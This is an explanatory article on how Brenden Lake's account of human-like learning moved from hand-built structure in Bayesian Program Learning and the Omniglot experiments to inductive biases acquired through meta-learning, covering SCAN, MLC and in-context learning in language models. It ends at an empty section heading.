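# Brenden Lake on built-in structure and meta-learned inductive biases

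## The 2015–2017 position: concepts as programs, and the structure learning needs

Brenden Lake is an associate professor of computer science and psychology at Princeton University who previously taught at New York University. His lab studies human abilities that the best AI systems lack, treating each as an open problem in both psychology and engineering.

People can learn from very little. Someone who sees one letter of an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognize it in another person's handwriting and write a passable copy. One drawing carries no information about how much drawings of that letter vary, so the learner must bring something beyond the example. Lake's account of what learners bring, and where it comes from, has changed. From 2015 to 2017 he argued that human-like learning needs structured representations, and he and his co-authors wrote much of their model's structure by hand.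 Since 2019 he has argued that ordinary neural networks can acquire human-like inductive biases through practice on many small learning problems.

### Inductive bias, priors and neural networks

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that leads a learner to prefer some generalizations over others. The word "bias" implies no fault here. A learner who sees one letter A could conclude that the concept covers only that exact pattern of ink, or every black mark on white paper. Both conclusions fit the data, and a learner with no inductive bias would have no reason to choose something in between.

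Bayesian models state the bias in numbers. The modeler lists or defines a set of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability before any data arrive, P(*h*), which is its prior. Each hypothesis also implies how probable the observed data *d* would be if it were true, P(*d* | *h*), its likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

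where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose the data are a picture of a plus sign. The writer may have drawn two straight lines that cross, or two right-angled strokes that touch at their corners. Both procedures leave the same ink, so the likelihoods are equal and only the prior separates them. If the crossing lines have a prior of 0.9 and the corners 0.1, those are also the probabilities after seeing the picture. Now suppose a slight gap at the center makes the picture ten times as probable under the corners. The balance becomes 0.9 × 1 against 0.1 × 10, and the corners narrowly win.

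A neural network trained from scratch also has an inductive bias, which lies in its layout and training procedure rather than in an explicit list of probabilities. The network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, which start at random values. A training program feeds it examples, measures the error in its outputs and changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is gradient descent, and backpropagation is the usual way of computing the changes. An example of bias in the layout is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, so a shape it can detect in one corner it can also detect in another. The network has to learn most of the rest from data, and flexible learners need a lot of it. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits at the time, supplied about 6,000 training examples of each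 digit.

### A character as a program for drawing it

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum took a Bayesian approach with programs as the hypotheses, which was unusual. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a handwritten character as a probabilistic program, a procedure with random choices that generates examples. The model learns a character by finding the drawing procedures most likely to have produced the image.

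BPL generates a character in a series of steps, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) give in full in the supplement to their article. The model first samples a number of strokes, where a stroke is everything between putting the pen down and lifting it. For each stroke it samples a number of sub-strokes, which are simple movements separated by brief pauses. It samples each sub-stroke from a library of primitive movements, and the choice depends on the previous movement, so familiar sequences such as a right-angled turn are likely. To vary a primitive's shape, the model samples five control points around the primitive's average, which define a smooth curve. It also samples the primitive's size. Finally, the model gives each stroke a relation to the strokes before it. The stroke can begin at an independent position, at the start or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along one.

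These choices define a character type, in the sense in which the letter A is a type. With κ strokes *S* and relations *R*, the prior probability of a type ψ is

P(ψ) = P(κ) ∏ P(*S*ᵢ) P(*R*ᵢ | *S*₁, …, *S*ᵢ₋₁)

The type is itself a program, and running it yields one written instance, or token. Each run adds motor noise: the control points and sizes shift a little, the strokes start in slightly different places, and the whole character may grow, shrink or move. The model then lays ink along the path of the pen, blurs the picture and flips some pixels at random. Two runs of one program therefore give two different drawings of the same letter. For *M* drawings, with tokens θ and images *I*, the whole model is

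P(ψ, θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᴹ⁾, *I*⁽¹⁾, …, *I*⁽ᴹ⁾) = P(ψ) ∏ P(*I*⁽ᵐ⁾ | θ⁽ᵐ⁾) P(θ⁽ᵐ⁾ | ψ)

BPL learns from a single image by running this process in reverse. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so a fast procedure proposes candidates. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide, turns the lines into a graph, and moves an imaginary pen over the graph in random walks until it has covered every edge. The walks favor going straight. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and retracing a line counts as a turn of 90. BPL then cuts the resulting strokes into sub-strokes, scores the candidates, keeps the best, and fine-tunes them until they reproduce the image closely. This produces a short list of weighted programs, five in the classification experiments. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits these programs to it, penalizing variation beyond what is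 normal between two drawings of the same character, and computes how probable the new image is given the old one.

The designers supplied much of this themselves. They decided that characters consist of strokes and strokes of sub-strokes, that a particular kind of curve describes each sub-stroke, that there are four kinds of relation, and that an instance is a noisy version of a type. They also wrote the ink model, set the permitted ranges of blur and pixel noise, and wrote the search procedure.

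Most of the numbers in that frame came from data. Lake and colleagues extracted about 55,000 sub-stroke movements from 30 "background" alphabets and grouped them into 1,250 primitives. From the same alphabets they estimated the typical number of strokes, where strokes tend to begin (mostly the upper left), the order in which primitives follow one another, and how much drawings of the same letter vary. They also estimated how strokes relate to each other. About 50% begin along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one and 5% at the start of one, while 34% begin independently.

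The prior in BPL was partly learned from experience, and Lake and colleagues already wrote in 2015 of "a learned inductive bias". They called the process learning-to-learn, which means using experience with earlier tasks to learn new, related ones faster. But this learning could only adjust probabilities within a vocabulary of strokes and relations that the designers had fixed, so BPL could not learn that characters come from a pen.

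### The Omniglot experiments

The team collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some of the alphabets are from natural languages, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, and others are invented, including one from the television series *Futurama*. The team took printed characters from an online encyclopedia of writing systems and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Omniglot includes the finished images and recordings of the movements that drew them. The team used 30 alphabets as background for training and the other 20 for evaluation.

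The main test was one-shot classification. Participants saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people did ten trials each, one for each of ten alphabets, and the models did the same task. Because few people know 30 alphabets, Lake and colleagues also retrained some models on two different sets of only five background alphabets.

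| Learner | Errors | Errors with five background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| People | 4.5% | |
| Siamese convolutional network, built to judge whether two images match | 8.0% | |
| BPL with its learned variability disrupted | 11.0% | |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| BPL limited to one continuous stroke | 14.0% | |
| Hierarchical Deep model, a probabilistic neural network | 34.8% | |
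| Direct comparison of image shapes | 38.8% | |

The five-alphabet result is the best evidence in the paper for built-in structure. BPL performed almost as well with a sixth as many alphabets to learn from, while the standard network's errors rose by more than half. The damaged versions of BPL also support built-in structure, since each did much worse than the intact model although the rest of the program stayed in place.

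Part of BPL's advantage over the networks may come from richer data, because it learned its library from pen recordings as well as images, while the networks trained on images alone. The Siamese network had advantages of its own, with ten extra alphabets for tuning and distorted copies of the training images, but it still made about twice as many errors as people did.

Recognition is only one use of a concept, so the team also ran what they called visual Turing tests. In the basic version, nine people each drew a new example of an unfamiliar character after seeing it once, and BPL produced nine examples. Judges saw the two sets side by side and correctly identified the machine's set 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Judges identified the machine's set more often when BPL lacked learned variability (80%) or multiple strokes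 (65%). Lake and colleagues helped BPL produce more varied examples by manually reweighting its programs by rank. Under its original probabilities, it would have repeated its single best-scoring program in most cases.

Judges who watched films of the characters being drawn did somewhat better, scoring 59%. They scored 71% when the experimenters scrambled what BPL had learned about the order and direction of strokes. In another test, people and BPL saw a few characters from a foreign alphabet and invented a new character to match, and judges scored 49%. When people and BPL invented characters without an example alphabet, judges scored 51% against a version of BPL that reused parts of familiar characters.

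Lake and colleagues acknowledged that BPL does not capture everything people see in a letter. It has no explicit notion of symmetry or parallel lines, and it cannot represent the crossbar of a 7 as optional. They said little about where the structure comes from. They wrote that the causal part of the representation, the knowledge that strokes produce characters, was "prewired" in the current models, but that learning-to-learn at a deeper level might conceivably construct it. They also expected that neural networks might meet the challenge by incorporating the same principles.

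### From handwriting to a general argument

A year later, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) extended the case from letters to intelligence in general. The final version appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017. Lake and his coauthors, Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT and Samuel Gershman of Harvard, contrast two views of learning. On the pattern recognition view, a learner discovers features that predict a label or a rewarding action. On the model building view, a learner builds a model of how the world produces its observations, and can then use that model to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They hold that human thought is fundamentally model building, with pattern recognition in a supporting role.

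Their main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds, bears and the cold. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), then a celebrated system that learned Atari games from screen pixels and the score, trained on each game for about 924 hours. On Frostbite, it scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester scored after two hours of practice. A later variant eventually reached 83% of the tester's score, but it was still at about 46% after 231 hours of play. Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum tried the game themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play on video and playing for at most 20 minutes, they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, both above the professional's average of 4,335.

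Two researchers playing informally is not an experiment, and both had a lifetime of experience. The point about goals is harder to rebut. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, barely beat a friend, or touch every ice floe exactly once. A player who has a model of the game can keep it and change only the goal. The DQN had learned which actions earn points on which screens under one scoring rule, so it needed new training for a new goal.

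Lake and colleagues argue that people can build such models so fast partly because of "start-up software", capacities that are present early in childhood. One is intuitive physics. By two months of age, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other. Lake and colleagues favor the idea that people carry something like the physics engine of a video game, which runs rough simulations of a scene. Such a simulator can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, and also what would happen if someone removed a block or bumped the table. PhysNet, a network from Facebook's researchers, matched people at judging whether towers in real photographs would fall, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgment about towers of two to four cubes.

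The other piece of start-up software is intuitive psychology. If one figure moves toward a box and a second blocks its way, infants and adults are likely to see the second as hindering the first. If the box holds something harmful that the first figure does not know about, the second is protecting it by making the same movement. An account based on visual cues would need a new exception for every such case, whereas a learner who attributes goals and beliefs can handle them all with the same concepts. Intuitive psychology also speeds up learning from others. A novice who watches an expert steer around the birds in Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

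The remaining ingredients carry over from BPL. Compositionality, the building of new ideas or expressions from known parts, lets someone understand an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. Causality requires the learner's model to resemble, at least in outline, the process that produced the data. BPL meets this requirement because its steps resemble writing, whereas a network can generate convincing digits by steps unrelated to handwriting. Learning-to-learn supplies knowledge that one example cannot, such as how much instances of a concept usually vary.

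Lake and colleagues argued that learning-to-learn works best when it operates on compositional and causal representations, so AI systems "might first need to adopt" such representations before they can get the full benefit of earlier experience. Lake's later work on meta-learning, in which a network improves at learning by practicing on many small problems, reverses this order and puts the experience first. Even in 2016, however, Lake and colleagues wanted to add their ingredients to deep learning rather than replace it. They proposed, for example, that networks could learn to make quick guesses so that a structured model would not need a slow search.

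### Innate or learned?

In their 2016 paper, Lake and colleagues answered an objection they had often heard. People come to Frostbite or a new alphabet after years of related experience and, some would add, millions of years of evolution, so a network that starts from nothing faces a different task. On this view, a network with equivalent pre-training might generalize as people do. Lake and colleagues agreed that people have a much richer starting point, which their ingredients describe. They were "less committed" about whether those ingredients come from genes or early experience.

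They were more doubtful about the proposed remedy. Training conventional networks on many related tasks "may not be sufficient", they wrote, and building the representations from scratch by gradient descent in a fixed architecture "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data is available". They reasoned that evolution can change a brain's structure, while gradient descent only changes the strength of connections within a structure somebody has already chosen. They suggested starting AI systems with infant-like knowledge, or with strong inductive biases that would guide learning toward it. The 2016 paper doesn't test this conjecture about training methods, though the poor performance of networks at the time supports it.

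The wording changed a little before publication. In the 2016 version, Lake and his coauthors remarked that the mind's representations are often symbolic and relational, so the brain is unlikely to rely on gradient-based learning alone. They cut this remark from the corresponding passage in 2017. They added an explicit statement that a core ingredient need not be innate or built in by engineers, and that they meant their discussion to be agnostic about origins. They also moved a concession about BPL from a footnote to the main text. They wrote that some of the structure BPL relies on is built in, whereas people might learn it, and that a human-like machine ultimately should learn it too.

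In 2017, Lake held that a learner must already have compositional and causal structure when it meets a new letter or game if it is to learn as people do. He left open whether that structure came from design, evolution or experience.

Twenty-seven commentaries appeared with the article. Many commentators found the list of ingredients useful but disagreed about where the ingredients come from and what form they take. One commentary argued that deep networks could learn to use prior knowledge without anyone building it in. Another called for agents that form their own models of the world with as little hand engineering as possible, arguing that ready-made models will not exist for most real problems. In their reply, the four authors recognized the old nature–nurture dispute in such objections, along with disputes over whether knowledge consists of coherent theories or fragments and whether it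 is symbolic. They tried to move past these disputes rather than take sides.

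## The later position: inductive biases acquired through practice

In 2016, Lake and his co-authors doubted that practice on many related tasks would be enough to give a conventional network compositional structure. In later work, Lake tested whether it would, starting with a simple problem on which standard networks failed almost completely.

### The SCAN test

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with the actions it calls for. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. SCAN uses only 13 words and six actions, and every command has exactly one correct answer, so a learner who has worked out the rules can carry out commands it has never seen.

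The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time while updating a running summary of it. A second recurrent network then turned the summary into actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best configuration got 99.8% right. A similar network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right.

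The "add jump" test was harder. The training set included "jump" only on its own, repeated until it made up about a tenth of all presentations. It also included every command that used only other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The networks then had to carry out commands that combined "jump" with other words. Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" should also understand "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of these commands right, and the configuration that did best across all the experiments got 0.08%.

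Networks did much better when Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" in the same way, reaching 90.3% accuracy. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions, whereas JUMP occurred only with the bare word "jump". Adding combined "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy only gradually, to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32, although a learner with a general rule for "twice" would not need any.

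Lake and Baroni suggested two remedies and thought researchers might combine them. One was to add structure to the networks, such as handwritten functions for words like "twice" or a separate memory for variables. The other was learning-to-learn, in which researchers train a network in many environments with similar rules and reward it for generalizing to new ones.

### A first trained solution

In *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, Lake (2019) combined some built-in structure with inductive biases learned through practice. He divided SCAN into many small learning problems, or episodes, each with study examples and queries to answer using them. In each episode, he randomly reassigned the meanings of the verbs "jump", "run", "walk" and "look", so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. Of the 24 ways to assign the four verbs to four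 actions, Lake used 23 for training and kept the correct one for the test.

A network in this position needs somewhere to keep the meanings that apply in the current episode, so Lake added an external memory. It stores each study command as a list of numbers called a key, and the matching actions as another list called a value. The network compares each word of the query with all the keys and retrieves a blend of the values:

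Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*m*) *V*

*Q* contains the lists for the query's words, *K* the keys and *V* the values, and *m* is the length of each list. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one key gets a weight of 0.9 and another gets 0.1, the result is 0.9 times the first key's value plus 0.1 times the second's.

For the test, Lake put only the four verbs and their correct meanings into the memory. The network got 99.95% of the "add jump" commands right, while a standard network without the memory got 0.03%. However, the two networks had seen different training data. The standard network had only seen "jump" alone, while the episodes had included commands like "jump twice", though never with all four verbs assigned their correct meanings. In a stricter version, Lake added 20 verbs and 20 actions and never paired "jump" with JUMP during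 training. The network with the memory still scored 98.71%, and a standard network trained on the larger vocabulary scored 12.26%.

The network still did poorly on commands that called for longer action sequences than any in training, with 16.64% accuracy. Lake wrote that he intended to explore "adding more symbolic machinery" so that the network could handle new symbols, and he thought such hybrids might also help with longer sequences. So in 2019 he still expected built-in structure to be part of the solution.

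### How meta-learning for compositionality works

Four years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, removed the special memory and used a standard transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer's attention layers already let it use one part of its input to look up another. Lake and Baroni named their training method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

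Kazuki Irie of Harvard and Lake give a small example of an episode in a later review, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). The letters stand for actions, and there are three study examples:

- jump → B
- jump twice → B B
- skip → A

The query is "skip twice" and the target is A A. The transformer receives the query and the study examples as one input. No example shows "skip twice", so the transformer has to combine what "twice" did to "jump" with the meaning of "skip". If it gives another answer a higher probability, gradient descent adjusts its connections to make A A slightly more probable. In the next episode, "skip" might mean C, and the correct answer to the same query would be C C.

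This reshuffling stops the network from memorizing. If "skip" always meant A, the network could store that fact in its connections and ignore the study examples, but it would then fail on new verbs. Because the meanings change, a stored answer to "skip twice" is right only by luck. To answer correctly in every episode, the network has to find the current meanings in the study examples and combine them. For the comparison with people, Lake and Baroni generated new rules for each episode as well, so the network also had to work out what words like "twice" did.

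Training adjusts the network's connections, written θ, to make the targets as probable as possible over all the episodes:

maximize Σ log *p*_θ(*Y*^target | *S*^demo, *X*^query)

Here *S*^demo is the set of study examples, *X*^query the queries, and *Y*^target the correct answers. Ordinary training on SCAN would maximize the probability of *Y* given *X* alone. Conditioning on the study examples as well gives the model practice at learning from examples in every episode.

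After training, the connections are frozen, and the network learns a new word's meaning only through the activity that the study examples produce in it. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), by contrast, finds a good starting point for the connections and then keeps adjusting them on each new task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) draw this contrast in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, a critique of MLC. In MLC, slow learning over many episodes shapes the connections. These connections are the network's inductive bias, acquired through practice, and they determine what it infers from a handful of new examples.

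### People and networks on the same task

To compare MLC with people, Lake and Baroni invented a language of nonsense words whose meanings are rows of colored circles. Four of the words name colors, and the other three are functions. In one version, "fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Since "lug" is blue, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

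Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions and answered 10 new ones, with the study examples still on the screen. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Many mistakes followed a pattern. In about a quarter of all mistakes, people gave each word one circle, as if the function words also named colors. People also often kept the outputs of "kiki" in the order of the words.

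MLC trained on 100,000 episodes, none of which used the rules from the human experiment. The most systematic of ten training runs answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% across the runs. They also had the best run sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, which is a fairer comparison with a group of people who disagree, and 82.4% of these samples were correct.

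The closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make mistakes. The training target was the correct answer in 80% of cases and an answer from a handwritten imitation of the human errors in the other 20%. They chose this ratio to match the human accuracy they had measured. The result still shows that one network can both follow rules and depart from them as people do. MLC also predicted fairly well which instructions people found harder, with a correlation of 0.79 over the ten queries.

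A second experiment tested people's biases directly. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without seeing any study examples. Most gave each word one circle (62.1%), kept the circles in the order of the words (79.3%) and gave every instruction a different meaning (93.1%). For this task, MLC trained on most participants' responses and predicted the responses of the others.

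Lake and Baroni scored the models by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to people's actual responses. Scores closer to zero are better. A lead of 8 points means the better model made the full set of responses about 3,000 times as probable as the other model did.

| Model | Learning from examples | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of symbols | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
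| MLC trained only to copy study examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Same transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | |
| Symbolic model with the correct rules and random slips | −538.8 | |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained on both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On learning from examples, MLC and the symbolic model with human biases predict people's answers equally well. Both were designed to make the same human-like errors, but the symbolic model was also given the correct rules, while MLC had to infer them from the 14 examples. The tie is therefore a good result for MLC. It isn't evidence that people lack symbolic rules, because a model made of such rules does just as well.

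MLC clearly outperforms the symbolic model at guessing without examples, but there it had the advantage of training on human responses. The symbolic model applied three biases that Lake and Baroni had written down and could not learn others from the data. Its poor score is evidence that those three biases leave out much of what people do. A richer symbolic model fitted to the same responses might have done better.

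The rows for the weaker networks are the best evidence that practice supplies the bias. The copying version had the same architecture and study examples as MLC but never practiced answering new queries, and it predicted people's answers far worse. The transformer without meta-learning trained only on the 14 study instructions and failed all ten queries in every run. All of these networks had essentially the same architecture, so the difference in how they generalized came from their training.

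Lake has since replaced the handwritten errors. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) return to the instruction task and train a larger transformer in two steps. In the first, called Bayesian distillation, the network trains on data sampled from a Bayesian model until it imitates that model's predictions. It then trains further on people's answers. The network scored −466.4 on held-out human answers after the first step and −343.6 after both. With human answers alone it scored −1,653.6, so the small set of human data was useful only after distillation.

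### Back to SCAN, and on to English sentences

Lake and Baroni also applied MLC to SCAN, this time without human-like errors in the training. On the "add jump" test, MLC made errors on 0.22% of commands, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with standard training. MLC's error rates were even lower on two tests of familiar words in new combinations, such as "around right".

COGS is a harder benchmark that requires translating English sentences, such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma", into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni reshuffled words within classes, for example among 406 common nouns, so that a noun's meaning changed from one episode to the next. They specified the classes themselves but did not tell the network which English word went with which logical symbol. On the 18 kinds of test that involve new words or new uses of words, MLC had an error rate of 0.87%, compared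 with 6.08% for standard training.

MLC got everything wrong on SCAN commands with longer outputs and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. In the experiment with colored circles, however, it correctly answered 77.8% of the queries that were longer than its study examples. The training for that experiment included practice at inferring and combining whole sets of rules, while the training for SCAN and COGS mostly reshuffled words. MLC could also learn rules absent from its training when they were of a familiar kind. Lake and Baroni tested 26 such rules, and the three best networks applied them correctly more than 99% of the time.

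### The problem of incentive and practice

Irie and Lake use these results to explain more generally why neural networks have failed at things people do easily. They attribute the failures to training rather than to the networks' architecture, which critics usually blame. Training typically neither rewards the skill that researchers want nor lets the network practice it, which Irie and Lake call the problem of incentive and practice.

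Irie and Lake's clearest case is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns to classify animals and then handwritten characters tends to lose the first skill. While the network learns the characters, its training objective measures only its performance on them, so it does not penalize forgetting the animals. A common remedy is to add a term to the objective that protects connections that mattered for the earlier task. Irie and Lake consider such remedies "indirect or ineffective translations of the desired objective", since preserving connections is not the same as preserving the skill.

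Their alternative is to put the whole sequence of tasks into a single episode. The study examples show the animals first and then the characters, and the queries cover both, so the network is penalized for anything it forgets. Irie and other colleagues had already tried this with a transformer variant whose memory has a fixed size, so it cannot keep all the examples. It learned to retain the earlier tasks on a standard test built from MNIST digits, where hand-designed learning algorithms had failed.

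Few-shot learning fits the same scheme. In each episode, the network sees one or a few labeled images of each class and then has to label new images. The labels change between episodes so that the network cannot memorize them. Networks trained this way have done well on Omniglot's handwritten characters. The idea predates Lake's use of it. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks to learn from a few examples, and in 2016 Adam Santoro and colleagues did the same for images.

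For multi-step reasoning, the query is a problem and the target is a full solution, including the intermediate steps. There are often no study examples, so this is closer to ordinary training on worked solutions than to meta-learning. This case supports the broader claim about incentives but provides little evidence about whether a network can learn how to learn.

The review moves away from Lake's 2016 advice to start AI systems with infant-like knowledge or strong inductive biases. Irie and Lake compare designing learning algorithms by hand to older attempts to write down the features that distinguish dogs from cats, which were replaced by networks that learned the features from data. They expect hand-designed learning algorithms to be replaced by learned ones in the same way. In most cases people still have to design the episodes, which Irie and Lake list among the limits of the approach.

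### Language models as an unplanned case

Large language models are a possible exception, because nobody divides their training text into episodes. They learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, and comparing the prediction with the actual text. Irie and Lake argue that ordinary text contains episodes anyway. An article may introduce an unfamiliar term and then use it in new combinations, and a model that learns the term at its first appearance will predict the rest of the article better. Textbooks with worked solutions provide practice in reasoning, and a model that remembers an earlier topic will better predict text that returns to it.

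This would explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its connections stay fixed. MLC does the same thing on a small scale. Irie and Lake offer the idea as a likely explanation of existing abilities. They did not test it, for example by removing such passages from the training text and measuring which abilities a model loses.

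Lake was slower to credit language models with compositional skill. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the colored-circle task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It got 58.0% right at best, and 14.0% when the examples came in random order. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues wrote that current language models handle a great variety of tasks without extreme sensitivity to wording or formatting. They still saw a gap between networks and people in compositionality, but judged it "smaller than ever before".

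Griffiths and colleagues also treat in-context learning as a form of meta-learning and conclude that a pretrained network can have completely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. These biases can favor compositional, rule-like behavior, which researchers had assumed to require explicit symbols. Griffiths and colleagues associate that older view with work such as probabilistic program induction, the approach behind BPL.

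## Continuity or reversal: how Lake connects the two phases

Lake does not appear to have said publicly that he changed his mind. His descriptions of his research stress what stayed the same, so the evidence for a change comes from comparing his papers.

### What Lake has said about his work

Learning-to-learn was part of Lake's program before BPL was published. The subtitle of his 2014 MIT doctoral thesis, *Towards more human-like concept learning in machines*, lists it alongside compositionality and causality. Lake compared the full model with versions that lacked an ingredient and concluded that all three contributed to its performance on each of six tasks.

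After the 2015 paper appeared, Joshua New interviewed Lake for the Center for Data Innovation in *5 Q's for Brenden Lake* and asked whether the research pointed toward software that learns as well as people do. Lake replied that the algorithm worked only for handwritten characters, but that its three principles were more general and "could also be incorporated into other machine learning paradigms". He also said that human-like algorithms would have to "learn the right form of representation", which bigger data sets alone would not provide.

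In 2017, Lake and his co-authors described two ways for neural networks to gain such principles. Engineers could build more structure and inductive biases into the networks, or the networks could learn the biases "from previous experience with related tasks". The second route is close to what Lake later did with meta-learning, although he and his co-authors doubted in the same article that it would be enough for conventional networks.

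Lake's current research page uses much of the same language. He writes that his lab "seeks the ingredients of intelligence" and has uncovered inductive biases missing from current models. He lists both meta-learning and neuro-symbolic modeling, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, among the lab's methods. His five selected publications include the 2015, 2017 and 2023 papers, but he doesn't comment on how they fit together.

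These texts show that Lake kept asking which biases allow people to learn so much from so little, but they are weaker evidence that his answer stayed the same. In the thesis, learning-to-learn meant building new concepts from pieces of related ones, within a kind of program that Lake had designed. In MLC, the compositional behavior itself has to come from practice. Causality has also become less prominent. It was one of the three original principles, but it is not among the four challenges that Irie and Lake use meta-learning to address.

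Lake had also worked with neural networks well before 2019. The earliest paper on Lake's page, from 2005, takes "a connectionist approach" to recognizing faces. Connectionism is the study of the mind through neural networks. James McClelland, a leading connectionist, co-authored three of Lake's papers from 2008 to 2011. In 2015, the year of BPL, Lake and others published a paper on using deep networks to predict people's judgments of how typical an image is of its category.

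### Both approaches at once

Lake published his first meta-learning solution to SCAN in 2019, which makes that year the obvious date for any switch from built-in structure to meta-learning. But earlier that year, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of other researchers' work on handwritten characters and criticized what meta-learning had achieved there.

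By then, researchers had trained networks on tens of thousands of episodes of matching new characters to single examples. The networks scored well, but mostly on an easier test in which the characters came from different alphabets. Researchers had also created far more training characters by rotating the existing ones. Lake and colleagues retrained one of the best methods, the prototypical network, for the original test. Its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the easier version.

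With only five background alphabets, the meta-trained network made errors on 30.8% of trials for one set of alphabets and 29.3% for another, compared with about 4% for BPL. Even the standard convolutional network did better. Lake and colleagues concluded that meta-learning was solving the problem "in very different ways than people and BPL". They described BPL's built-in assumptions as "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from so little background experience. They also objected that the networks could only classify characters, not draw or invent them.

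Lake's success with SCAN later that year is consistent with this result, because he could create new SCAN episodes by reshuffling the meanings of words, while five alphabets provide only 146 characters to practice on. Still, his emphasis changed. In 2019, he and his co-authors treated human-like learning of characters as an unsolved problem that required more causal and compositional structure, "whether learned or built in". Five years later, Irie and Lake presented few-shot learning as one of the classic challenges that meta-learning helps networks overcome.

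Lake was meanwhile trying to combine the two approaches in one model. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept the outline of BPL's drawing program but replaced many of its handwritten parts with neural networks. Their model draws a character one stroke at a time on a canvas *C*:

1. A network looks at the canvas and samples a starting point *y* from *p*(*y* | *C*).
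2. A second network samples the path of the stroke, *x*, from *p*(*x* | *y*, *C*).
3. An ordinary graphics procedure adds the stroke to the canvas.
4. A third network looks at the new canvas and decides whether to stop or draw another stroke.

Feinman and Lake wrote the program that sets the order of these steps. The new model learns what tends to happen at each step from drawings of the 30 background alphabets. It has no fixed list of stroke relations like BPL's, but it can learn where strokes usually meet because its input includes the drawing so far.

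Feinman and Lake gave two reasons for loosening BPL's structure. First, BPL assumes that a character's strokes are largely independent, which is untrue of real characters, so the characters it generates from its prior alone look too simple. Second, building such a model takes a lot of expert knowledge. They cited one of the commentaries on the 2017 article for the second point, so by 2020 Lake was repeating a criticism that others had made of his approach.

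The new model, with its looser structure, was less accurate than BPL on one-shot classification, with an error rate of 5.7% compared with 3.3%. Feinman and Lake attributed BPL's advantage to its rigid relations between strokes. Without them, some of the new model's drawings had sloppy joins. The model still outperformed the other networks trained on the same background characters, the best of which had an error rate of 7.3%. It could also divide a character into strokes, draw new examples and invent new characters, although Feinman and Lake had not yet tested its drawings on human judges.

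They recommended different amounts of structure for different problems. They thought it was useful to build in knowledge about a process that people understand well, such as handwriting, and suggested that more generic networks might be appropriate where the process is less clear.

Programs remained part of Lake's research after MLC. His 2025 publications include *Goals as reward-producing programs*, written with Guy Davidson and others, and a conference paper on inferring people's goals with such programs. They also include work on teaching networks new words through meta-learning.

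### Symbols as a description of the problem

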